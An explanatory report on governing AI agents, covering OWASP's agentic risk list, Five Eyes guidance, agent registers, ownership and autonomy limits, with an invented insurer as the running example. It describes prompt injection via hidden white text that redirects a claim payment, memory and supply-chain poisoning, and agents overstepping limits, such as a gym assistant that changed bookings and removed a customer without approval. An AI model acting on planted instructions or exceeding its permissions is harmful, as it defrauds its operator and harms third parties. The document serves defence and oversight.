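# Governance, Compliance and Standards for Securing AI Agents

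## What technical guidance covers and what it leaves to the organisation

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Engineers help secure an agent by isolating it from other systems, restricting its permissions and checking its inputs. A good deal of technical guidance now covers this work. The organisation that runs the agent also has to decide what the agent may do and answer for the result, find out which laws apply, keep records that an auditor will accept, and monitor the suppliers whose software the agent depends on. People disagree about how much of an agent's security depends on this organisational work, and whether the work requires anything beyond the security management that most large firms already have.

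### Agents, chatbots and prompt injection

A chatbot produces text, and a person reads it and decides what to do. An agent uses the same sort of language model, but software connects the model to tools, outside data, a memory and a planning process. The model receives a goal and picks an action. The software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, which picks the next action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, lists the traits that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems: they work from underspecified objectives, act autonomously, pursue goals and make long-term plans. Some can also create further agents to handle parts of a task.

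An invented example is a European motor insurer that also holds a licence in New York. Its agent reads claims emails, looks up policies and pays claims up to €2,000. It handles 400 claims a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, or one every 3.6 minutes. If every claim were for €2,000, the agent would pay out €800,000 a day. The language model belongs to a vendor. The agent reaches its tools and data through three servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to make such connections, and a volunteer maintains one of the servers.

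Anyone can send that agent an email, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in the text it reads. The agent's software puts the email into the same stream of text as the insurer's own instructions, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. A claimant could add a line in white type, invisible to a human reader, stating that a supervisor has approved the claim and giving a new bank account. If the insurer's agent were misled by that line, it would send the money, whereas a chatbot would only write something false.

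Filters catch some of these attempts. The six agencies recommend them but describe input controls as a partial remedy, so a careful designer assumes that some injected text will get through and asks what the agent's permissions would then allow it to do. Giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs is called "excessive agency". *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a community that publishes lists of software security risks, raised excessive agency from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications.

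An agent with too much freedom can do harm without any attacker. GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system so it could reserve classes beyond the permitted period, and that removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either step, and the assistant could not put the customer back.

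### Governance, compliance and the ecosystem

Governance determines who may make decisions about an agent, who is accountable for the result, and how the organisation checks both. At the insurer, it would determine whether the head of claims or the head of IT may raise the €2,000 limit, and who must explain a bad payment to the board.

Compliance means meeting duties set by law, regulators, contracts or adopted standards, and being able to prove it, which is often harder. An insurer whose staff check every large payment but keep no record of the checks will struggle to convince a regulator that they took place.

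The ecosystem consists of the model makers, tool suppliers, standards bodies, auditors and insurers on whom an agent's security depends. The claims agent depends on both its model vendor, which has a contract with the insurer, and the volunteer, who has promised the insurer nothing.

### OWASP's risk list and builder's guide

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and a review board assessed the result. The board included members from NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) ties six of the ten risks to a named incident. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* briefly defines several of the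 less obvious risks.

| Code | Risk | What happens | Incident OWASP names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden prompts redirect the agent, for instance to leak data | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
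| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or calls runs in ways nobody intended | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information skews later decisions | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, intercepts or alters messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents, tools and workflows | None |
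| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People believe a confident explanation and approve a harmful action | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent drifts, or an attacker takes it over, and it does harm outside its scope | Replit |

Some of the participating companies, including Lasso Security and Palo Alto Networks, sell products for securing agents, so they benefit if the risks look large. The named incidents are a better reason to take the list seriously than the number of contributors.

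OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) offered "concrete technical recommendations" to builders and defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance* listed the guide's readers as AI engineers, software developers and security staff. The current edition, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, came out on November 10, 2026. It covers secure architecture, threat mitigation, identity and access, runtime protection, supply chain security and assurance testing, for single agents and groups of them. (Assurance means grounds for confidence in a system's security, usually from someone other than its builder.) OWASP wrote it for developers, security architects and defenders, who in most companies cannot accept a business risk on the firm's behalf or sign a contract with a supplier.

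OWASP covers governance in its own document, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, which surveys governance models, frameworks and regulation and adds decision-makers to the intended readers. It also has a maturity model for grading how well an organisation can oversee its agents, and a crosswalk that matches the risks OWASP identifies to controls in other frameworks. Publishing these separately makes it easy for an engineering team to download the builder's guide and never open the governance report, though OWASP may have divided the material for convenience rather than because governance is a separate subject.

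### The Five Eyes guidance

On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance from the Five Eyes, a group of five countries that share intelligence. CISA wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July.

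The agencies wrote their guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It covers attacks on agents based on large language models and harm caused by the agents' own behaviour. Their main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, that rules out the insurer's agent, which handles customers' personal details and pays out money. The insurer might reply that a €2,000 cap makes each payment low-risk, and the agencies don't give a figure that would settle the argument.

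The agencies sort the risks into five categories. One is privilege risk, which comes from giving an agent more access than it needs. In their example, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent.

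Design and configuration risks come from how engineers assemble the system, such as when the software checks a permission only at start-up. Behaviour risks arise when an agent obeys the wrong person or pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world, through which one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input.

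The remaining category is accountability. The agencies describe a payment approval system in which separate agents plan, retrieve information and execute. When the system makes a wrong payment, investigators cannot easily tell which component or design choice caused the error, because each agent did a small part of the job, the logs are fragmented and the models' reasoning is opaque. This makes it hard to assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance. Running the task again may not help, since identical prompts can lead to different actions.

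The advice that follows is more detailed on monitoring and auditing than on governance. The agencies make fourteen recommendations on monitoring and auditing, many of them specific enough for an engineer to start work on. Under "Governance" they make three, each one line long: maintain policies for autonomous agents, define legal accountability and risk ownership in those policies, and teach staff about AI. The guidance does not say who should own the claims agent. The agencies probably could not have gone much further in a document for five countries and every industry, because the right owner for an agent differs from one firm to the next.

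US federal documents written since autumn 2026 use "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI", because the president ordered agencies on September 29 to change the term (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The lawyer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI and that older documents don't need rewriting. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is therefore a new name for a project that began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems.

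### One rule and what it leaves open

The six agencies tell operators to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. After the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice to individuals. The mechanism is fairly simple, since the software only has to hold the action, show it to a person and wait for approval. Whether the rule protects anybody depends mostly on factors outside the software.

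The agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions count as "high impact". They suggest classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and give examples such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. But they don't specify how the insurer should classify a €1,500 payment. One mistaken payment of that size is trivial for a motor insurer, but the same error repeated across a day's 400 claims would cost €600,000. The head of claims will probably want a high threshold and the finance director a low one, and if nobody decides between them, the engineer who writes the code will set it.

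If a person had to approve a payment on every claim, a clerk on an eight-hour shift would see about 133 of the day's 400 claims. The other 267 would wait until morning, or the insurer would have to pay for evening and night staff. The agent's explanations can also mislead the clerk, which OWASP lists as a separate risk (ASI09). Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that confident, polished explanations have misled human operators into approving harmful actions. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary can't check it against the claim. So the insurer has to decide what the clerk sees, how many minutes each case gets, and whether a clerk can refuse a payment without a manager complaining about the backlog.

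The insurer will also need evidence, meaning records that show a control existed and worked. A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a stated risk and can be checked. The agencies advise logging what the agent does, denying it write access to the logs, and holding any request to delete them until a human has reviewed it. They warn that the logs will be very large and often repetitive, but they do not say who must be able to find the right entry when a regulator asks about it two years later. A log may also show that the clerk clicked "approve" but not whether the clerk had opened the claim.

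An engineer also cannot settle which law, if any, requires the approval. The joint guidance is not law, and the Australian edition carries a notice that readers should not treat it as legal advice. The insurer might owe human review to a European regulator, a New York regulator, a business partner under contract, or nobody. The difference matters because managers can relax their own rule when the backlog grows, but they cannot relax a legal duty.

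Finally, suppliers change their products. Suppose one of the agent's tools prepares a payment and waits for a second command before sending it, and the insurer requires human approval before that second command. An update then merges the two commands into one. The approval rule and the approval screen are both still in place, but the payment now goes out before anyone sees the request. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, with regular verification, which would catch the change if the insurer had assigned someone to do the verifying. If the tool came from the volunteer, no contract would require anyone to announce the update.

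### Whether ordinary security management is enough

That example helps show why technical controls also need governance. A permission system can enforce a limit, but someone has to choose it. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker used access that the company had granted. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, but the company also had nobody responsible for reviewing those permissions after launch. The agencies conclude that governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight are "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". They add that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* argues similarly that OWASP's list helps security teams explain why their existing controls may fall short and where they need more governance.

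The rival view is that ordinary security management already covers all this, and the agencies themselves provide much of the argument for it. They want organisations to handle AI security within established cyber security frameworks, not as a standalone discipline, because AI systems are IT systems that run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. CISA listed alignment with existing frameworks first among the recommendations in its announcement. A real insurer of any size would already have payment limits for staff, periodic access reviews, a list of suppliers and an incident procedure. On this view, it should add the agent to each of these rather than set up a new AI committee with its own forms, which would mostly blur who is in charge.

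These positions conflict less than they appear to, so the agencies can hold both. Payment limits and access reviews are already forms of governance. People who want to keep agents inside the existing framework accept that someone must do this work, and are arguing about where it belongs. The remaining dispute is about how much of that framework works for agents without changes.

Some existing security procedures work for agents, but others fit badly. A supplier list, for example, can include an MCP server as easily as a payroll company. But a yearly access review suits a clerk whose job changes slowly, while an update can change an agent's tools overnight. An incident procedure that starts by looking for an intruder would have found none in the gym case. An insurer could fix both problems within its ordinary security management, but only if someone noticed that the procedures were designed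 for human employees.

A harder objection is that governance produces policies and registers but little protection, whichever part of the company is responsible for it. With the merged payment commands, the insurer could show an auditor a genuine written rule, approval screen and list of approvers while the agent was paying claims without supervision. The agencies' guidance cannot settle this objection, because the agencies illustrate it with hypothetical scenarios and give no figures comparing organisations that followed it with those that did not.

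## Listing the agents and naming who answers for them

An organisation can't limit, review or switch off an agent it doesn't know about, so the organisational work begins with a list. Someone has to find the agents, including any that staff adopted without asking, enter each one in a register, name its owner and set a date to review or remove it. CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026) puts an inventory of current AI use in the first 30 days of a 90-day plan. Damore's *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the toolkit came out of weekly meetings of more than 30 chief information security officers.

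The insurer knows about its claims agent but may not know about an email assistant that one of its claims handlers connected to a work mailbox to draft replies to garages. The assistant also reads customers' emails, and nobody in IT has checked what else it can do. OWASP calls such unapproved tools "shadow AI" and puts them in AT0, the lowest of its adoption tiers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Few of them go through a purchasing department. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* describes agents that arrive as a plugin, a newly enabled feature in software the firm already uses, or a quick internal script that gains access to several systems.

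### Finding the agents that staff adopted

In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the previous year, and 41% had done so more than once, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting environments. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

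Of the same respondents, 68% were highly confident they could see their agents, which the Alliance sees as a contradiction. Together, the figures mean that at least half were confident and had also found an agent they didn't know about. Some of them may be complacent, but others may be confident because they looked for unknown agents and found them. Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern among more than 650 senior security leaders. Of these, 90% claimed visibility into their AI use and 59% confirmed or suspected shadow AI. ArmorCode, a security vendor, co-produced that survey.

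Estimates of how many unknown agents a firm has vary widely. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a Fortune 500 company that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 on its computers. CrowdStrike's president told this story on stage while launching CrowdStrike's agent-security product. In Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents*, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Zenity, which also sells agent security, commissioned that survey of 445 professionals.

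Part of the difference may come from what each firm counts. NHI Management Group, a training company, points out that some products count only fully autonomous agents, while others include assistants and automated workflows. If a product counts every installed copy separately, one coding assistant on 5,000 laptops adds 5,000 agents. The insurer should decide what counts as an agent before it starts its list. It could include anything that uses company data or credentials to act through a tool, with one entry for each kind of agent and a note of how many copies are running.

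The easiest agents to find are those with a login grant. When the handler connected the email assistant, the mail platform asked for permission and issued the assistant a token, a digital key that works without the handler's password. The platform records each grant, so an administrator can list them. Obsidian Security's *The AI Agents Your Security Tools Can't See* describes these agents as a small part of the total. If the handler had pasted claims into a personal AI account at home, there would be no grant to find.

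Network records catch some of what login grants miss. The firm searches its web traffic logs for connections to known AI services and traces them to particular machines. State of AI's *The Shadow AI Audit*, an anonymous guide, suggests going back 90 days and estimates that the job takes 8 to 16 hours of staff time. The method misses personal devices and home networks. It also shows only that a machine contacted an AI service, not whether the software on that machine could change a customer's record.

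Many firms already run data-loss prevention software, which raises an alert when sensitive information seems to be leaving the company. According to Cyberhaven, agents launch processes, read local files and call a model over the internet without a person starting each transfer, and traditional products don't recognise this pattern. An agent that wrongly changed records inside the insurer's systems might not trigger an alert, since no data would leave. Cyberhaven finds the most shadow agents on developers' machines, where monitoring software on the device has a better chance of catching them.

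Expense claims and the inventories of AI platforms are also worth checking, and Obsidian Security's *Shadow AI Detection* (2026) includes both among its methods. Expense claims reveal paid subscriptions but not free tools. Platform inventories matter because employees can now build agents inside products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, as Nudge Security's *Shadow AI agent discovery methods compared* (2026) explains. An inventory covers only its own platform, so the insurer would have to ask each platform's administrator.

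The remaining method is to ask staff. State of AI recommends an "amnesty" survey, in which they can declare the tools they use without punishment. A survey can uncover tools used on personal phones that no log covers, but it misses people who distrust the amnesty and people who don't realise that a feature they switched on is an agent. How the firm treats the first few employees who come forward will probably decide how many others do. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, said at Infosecurity Europe that "people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability". The security chiefs also want business teams to have a clear way to experiment safely instead of vague restrictions.

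Most of this advice on discovery comes from companies that sell discovery tools and benefit if the cheap methods seem to miss agents. But the gaps they describe follow from how those methods work, so the insurer can verify them itself. Before buying anything, it could see how many agents it finds through login grants, platform inventories and a staff survey, which need no new software.

After finding an agent, the firm has to approve it, replace it with an approved tool or shut it down. The security chiefs' plan schedules the first approvals for production use between days 61 and 90. That is too late for an agent already reading customers' emails in week two, so the insurer would need a quicker temporary measure, such as blocking the agent's access to the mailbox until someone has reviewed it.

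### What the register contains

The NHI Management Group describes a register as the authoritative record of a firm's agents, the credentials they use, the tools they can call and the systems they can reach. The group says that when registers fail, it is usually because teams list the models' names but leave out the owners, the permissions and the events that should lead to an agent's removal.

A list of models also leaves out most of the software. Snyk (2026), a security vendor, analysed more than 3,000 enterprise accounts and found about three times as many AI components as a list of models showed. The rest included agent frameworks, databases and MCP servers. For the claims agent, a register of models would list only the vendor's model and omit all three servers.

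CyberRisk Alliance reserves its own inventory tracker for subscribers, but a firm can build a workable register from the fields that NHI Management Group lists. Here is an invented entry for the claims agent:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Read claims emails, look up policies and pay claims |
| Owner | Head of claims (named person), with a named deputy |
| Technical contact | Lead engineer for claims systems |
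| Account | Its own; the agent acts for the insurer, never in an employee's name |
| Permissions | Read the claims mailbox and policy records; pay up to €2,000 per claim |
| Tools | Three MCP servers, with the version of each |
| Data | Names, contact details, policies, bank accounts |
| Suppliers | Model vendor (contract); volunteer maintaining one server (no contract) |
| Volume | 400 claims a day |
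| Who can suspend it | Head of claims; security analyst on duty |
| Next review | March 1, 2027, or at any change of model, tool or permission |
| Removal | When the insurer replaces the claims system, or if nobody takes over ownership |

The entry is useful only while it is accurate, and an engineer could raise the payment limit without updating the entry. NHI Management Group recommends registering each agent when it goes live, updating the entry automatically as the software changes, and regularly comparing the register with what discovery tools find. It wants firms to treat any mismatch as a security event. The insurer could also export the account's actual permissions every month and compare them with the entry.

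How current the register needs to be depends on the firm. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase* reports that only 21% of organisations keep a real-time register of their agents, based on a survey with Strata, which sells identity software. That standard is demanding, and an insurer with a dozen agents might be in little danger if it instead keeps an accurate list and checks it every week. A firm where hundreds of employees build agents would struggle to keep its register current by hand.

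### Why an agent needs its own account

Suppose the engineer had let the claims agent log in with a senior claims handler's account. The agent would have all of the handler's access, including to files it doesn't need for paying small claims. The payment log would list the agent's payments under the handler's name, so an investigator couldn't easily tell which of them had made a wrong payment. The security team couldn't suspend the agent without also locking out the handler.

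The arrangement gets worse when the handler resigns. If IT closes the account on the handler's last day, claims payments stop. If someone notices in time and keeps the account open, the agent goes on paying claims under a former employee's login, possibly for years.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. A central system should issue and track these identities, and the organisation should tie each one to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the guidance in January. The current version, 1.5, is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in May and updated in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

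IMDA also wants a record of whether an agent acts independently or on behalf of a particular person. The claims agent acts for the insurer, while the email assistant acts for the handler, so the log entry for each message the assistant sends should identify both the assistant and the handler. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a handler who may approve payments only up to €1,000 could not set up an agent that pays €2,000.

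Current systems don't fully support listing agents and naming who answers for them. IMDA notes that login systems typically assume one individual per account and have trouble when an agent serves several people with different permissions, or creates other agents and passes work to them. *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell their agents' actions from their staff's. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and 49% can audit every agent action. If both figures come from the same respondents, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and can't audit everything they do.

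A separate account solves the problem of the departing handler but creates a smaller one, because the account keeps working after the agent's owner leaves. The insurer's procedure for leavers therefore needs an extra step. Before the person's last day, the personnel department searches the register for their name, and the line manager appoints a new owner for any agent they own. If nobody will take the agent on, the insurer should probably retire it.

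### Dividing the responsibility

Many firms have not named an owner for their AI agents. Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released* covers a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 383 IT and security professionals from August and September 2025. In the survey, 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities, and 51% named a lack of clear ownership among their most significant problems. Oasis Security, which sells identity management, paid for the survey. Its chief executive recommended assigning ownership, putting policy in writing and automating the rest, though a firm can do the first two without buying anything from Oasis.

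Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that a later Alliance survey of 228 professionals in January 2026 also found that responsibility for how agents log in and what they can reach was fragmented.

IMDA divides the work among four internal groups: key decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. It presents this division as an illustration, since firms differ. Its framework also includes a case study from PwC Singapore, which uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports and has divided responsibility by use case. The last column of the table shows how the insurer might adapt both approaches.

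| Role | IMDA's illustration | PwC's report-drafting agents | The insurer's claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and executives | Set goals, permitted uses and the approach to risk | Firm-wide AI governance applies | Decide whether an agent may pay claims at all |
| Security chief | Sets baseline safeguards; tests for weaknesses | A technology risk team advises on controls and access | Sets minimum safeguards; can suspend the account |
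| Business owner | No separate role; department leaders are among the decision makers | Confirms the business need and remains accountable for responsible use | Head of claims answers for the payments |
| Developer | Designs, tests and monitors the agent; educates users | Builds and maintains the agents; watches for model changes | Keeps the agent within its registered permissions |
| User | Follows policy, attends training, reports faults | Reviews and approves each draft before use | Claims staff handle referred cases and report errors |

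PwC's version is the better model for a register because it names one person who answers for a particular agent, while IMDA's only gives each team a job. PwC's version can't be copied exactly, however. Its users check every draft before relying on it, so they catch some of the agents' mistakes. The claims agent sends money without a person reading each case, so the head of claims has more to answer for than PwC's use case owner.

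The head of claims is a better owner for the agent than the security chief or the developer. The head of claims can decide how many wrong payments the insurer should tolerate in return for paying honest customers faster, and already has to explain the department's losses. The developer understands the software best but can't make that decision. The security chief has the expertise and usually runs the register, but would then own every agent in the company and be checking their own office's work. Because the head of claims lacks technical knowledge, the register lists a separate technical contact.

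IMDA would also accept a department as the party behind an agent's identity. A department remains in place when staff leave, but a named person can explain to the board why a payment went wrong. The insurer can get most of both benefits by assigning ownership of the agent to a post and recording who holds it.

Firms often record such divisions in a RACI table, which marks who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, who is consulted and who is informed. These tables are easy to get wrong. *RACI Matrix*, a set of templates on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes a table for agents that employees build for personal use. It lists the compliance officer as responsible for recording such an agent in the inventory, but lists nobody as accountable. It also assigns the job of documenting the agent's purpose to the AI governance lead, while the summary underneath assigns it to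 the agent's creator. If a firm copied the template, each of them could assume the other was doing it.

The board needs much less detail. CyberRisk Alliance lists eight questions that a security chief should be able to answer for executives, beginning with where the firm uses agents, which uses carry the most risk and who owns those risks. A security chief can answer the first and third directly from a good register. Under the toolkit, every agent should have an owner, but each firm chooses which executive takes that role.

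### Review and removal

Agents tend to remain in place after they are no longer needed. In the survey that Token Security funded, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. The Cloud Security Alliance uses the term "retirement debt" for the risk that builds up as forgotten agents keep their permissions and credentials.

To remove an agent, someone therefore has to stop the software, revoke the agent's tokens, close its account and delete its access on each connected system, while keeping the logs. This must be done quickly if an attacker may have the credentials. In the Oasis-funded survey, 24% of organisations took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible exposure. The claims agent could keep sending money during such a delay, so the insurer should rehearse the procedure and time it.

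At each review, the head of claims would confirm that the insurer still needs the agent, compare its actual permissions with the register and sign for another period. A busy manager can sign without checking. A partial remedy is to make access expire unless the owner renews it, in line with IMDA's advice that authorisations should generally be time-bound. A forgotten agent then loses its access automatically. This works well for the email assistant, whose handler can do without it for a morning. But if the claims agent's access expired overnight, customers would wait for their money, so the insurer would want to warn the head of claims weeks ahead and have staff ready to take over the payments.

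## Setting how much each agent may do alone

The register entry for the claims agent lets it pay up to €2,000 per claim, but nobody has yet shown that this limit is safe. The right limit depends on how much the insurer is willing to lose and how quickly it would notice a fault. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* (June 2026) offers a method for matching an agent's freedom to the organisation's ability to oversee it.

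OWASP's 2025 edition mostly described threats that seemed plausible. By 2026, OWASP could tie nearly every category of agent risk to published software flaws, vendors' warnings or breach reports, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. OWASP separates supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous agents, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools*. These types differ sharply in the damage they can do, especially when an agent has lasting memory and broad permissions.

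### OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model

Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the report, presented the model at a conference on June 4 (Poireault, 2026, *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*). Fogel complained that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. Their oversight still suits assistants that make suggestions to a person, but their teams already run custom agents and groups of agents.

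The model grades each use of an agent on two scales. The adoption tier records what kind of agent it is.

| Adoption tier | Kind of agent | Invented example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI: staff use a tool without the organisation's knowledge or approval | The claims handler's email assistant |
| AT1 | Vendor-embedded assistant: the vendor controls it and the organisation only uses it | A writing assistant inside the office software |
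| AT2 | Platform-integrated: an AI platform uses the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code | A search tool that answers questions from policy documents |
| AT3 | Citizen-developer agent: an employee sets up its steps and prompts without writing code, and it acts on real data | An agent that a manager built to sort garage invoices |
| AT4 | Code-executing agent: it writes and runs code with privileges on a computer or in the cloud | A coding assistant on a developer's laptop |
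| AT5 | Custom in-house agent: the organisation built it and controls its identity, tools and boundaries | The claims agent |

The governance maturity level records how well the organisation can oversee the agent. Level 2 calls for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, tools, data and software components in a system. Level 3 calls for kill switches, which let staff stop an agent at once.

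| Governance maturity level | Rules and responsibility | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0: unaware and ad hoc | The organisation doesn't recognise that agents carry risks of their own, and has no policies for them | Minimal logs; staff handle incidents as ordinary IT faults |
| Level 1: experimentation without guardrails | Pilots run without set limits on autonomy or rules for escalation; responsibility is diffuse | Occasional attack tests, but nothing continuous |
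| Level 2: policy-defined, human-in-the-loop | Policies link each use to the law; there is a named owner; a person must decide high-impact cases | Logs, version records and a bill of materials exist; staff check periodically |
| Level 3: integrated, continuous oversight | The organisation treats agents as critical infrastructure and sets their freedom by risk; software enforces the policies | Live dashboards show unusual behaviour; staff can use kill switches |

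Accounts of the model differ on how many tiers and levels it has. Poireault lists these six tiers and four levels, but also describes tiers that continue to multi-agent and federated systems and governance levels that end in adaptive, automated enforcement. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* adds a Level 4, at which the organisation keeps adjusting its controls as agents, threats and regulations change. So the full model probably has at least five levels and some tiers above AT5. The difference doesn't affect the insurer, because its claims agent works alone and its governance is well short of Level 4.

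Fogel plotted the two scales against each other in a colour-coded table. In the green cells, governance matches the kind of agent in use. In the yellow cells, the security and governance teams may not see everything the agent does. In the red cells, an organisation has deployed agents without the governance they need, and Fogel advised against operating there.

An organisation in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until the organisation's existing controls are good enough. Fogel argued that strengthening the old controls is not enough, because agents work at machine speed and monitoring has to keep up. OWASP's examples of controls for agents include a live baseline of normal behaviour, a way to contain or stop an agent in real time, and credentials that expire quickly.

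Matching oversight to autonomy is an older idea than AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance points to the rules for self-driving vehicles and drones. A car that needs an attentive driver doesn't have to pass the same validation as one that mostly drives itself, and a drone flying autonomously over a crowd faces stricter requirements than one a person steers over farmland.

### Placing the claims agent in the table

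The claims agent belongs in AT5 because the insurer built it and decides which account, tools and limits it has. The fit is imperfect, though, since a volunteer controls one of its three servers.

The insurer meets two of the requirements for governance Level 2, with a named owner and a register that records the version of each tool. But Level 2 also requires a person to decide high-impact cases and a policy that links the agent to the insurer's legal duties, and the insurer has neither. It is safer to claim a level only after meeting all of its requirements, which puts the insurer at Level 1.

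Level 1 describes pilot projects, but this agent could pay out €800,000 in a day. Fogel's description makes that a red cell. The insurer must therefore improve its oversight or give the agent less freedom, and needs to know how much of either would be enough.

### What a fault could cost

For payments, a simple multiplication gives the answer:

possible loss = claims per hour × hours until someone stops the payments × limit per claim

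The agent handles 400 claims a day, or 100 every six hours. Suppose the vendor updates its model one evening, and the agent starts paying the maximum on every claim, valid or not. If nobody notices for six hours, the insurer loses up to €200,000.

Now suppose the board is willing to lose €25,000 to a single fault. The table shows what that allows.

| Time until payments stop | Claims paid | Loss at €2,000 per claim | Limit that keeps the loss to €25,000 |
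|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8.3 | €16,700 | €3,000 |
| 1 hour | 16.7 | €33,300 | €1,500 |
| 1 hour 15 minutes | 20.8 | €41,700 | €1,200 |
| 6 hours | 100 | €200,000 | €250 |
| 16 hours (a night with no staff) | 267 | €533,300 | €94 |

With hourly checks, the limit on each payment should be about €1,500. Claims arrive every 3.6 minutes, so some hours contain 17, and 17 payments of €1,500 come to €25,500. A limit of €1,470 keeps the total for even those hours just under €25,000.

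OWASP's two remedies each reduce one term in the multiplication. Better monitoring shortens the time until payments stop, and less autonomy lowers the limit. The insurer could keep its present staff and accept a limit of €250 or less, or it could pay for hourly checks through the night and allow up to €1,470. It could also move from one to the other in stages, as in the "autonomy ladders" in OWASP's Level 3. The agent might start at €250, go up to €1,470 once the hourly checks have worked for three months, and drop back whenever they lapse.

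The calculation assumes that the fault affects every claim, that each payment reaches the limit and that the insurer recovers nothing. These assumptions are suitably pessimistic for a worst case. But it also assumes, optimistically, that every check finds the fault and that payments then stop immediately. If stopping them takes another 15 minutes, the limit has to fall to €1,200. If the first hourly check misses the fault and the next one catches it, the loss at the €1,500 limit doubles to €50,000.

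The other optimistic assumption is that claims keep arriving at the usual rate. An attacker could send 1,000 false claims in an hour, which would cost €1.5 million at €1,500 each. The insurer therefore also needs a limit on total payments, such as a circuit breaker that halts all automatic payments once they reach €25,000 within an hour, until a person restarts them. If genuine claims average €600, payments in a normal hour come to about €10,000, which leaves a reasonable margin. A hailstorm could still trip the breaker, and staff would then have to decide whether the surge in claims was legitimate.

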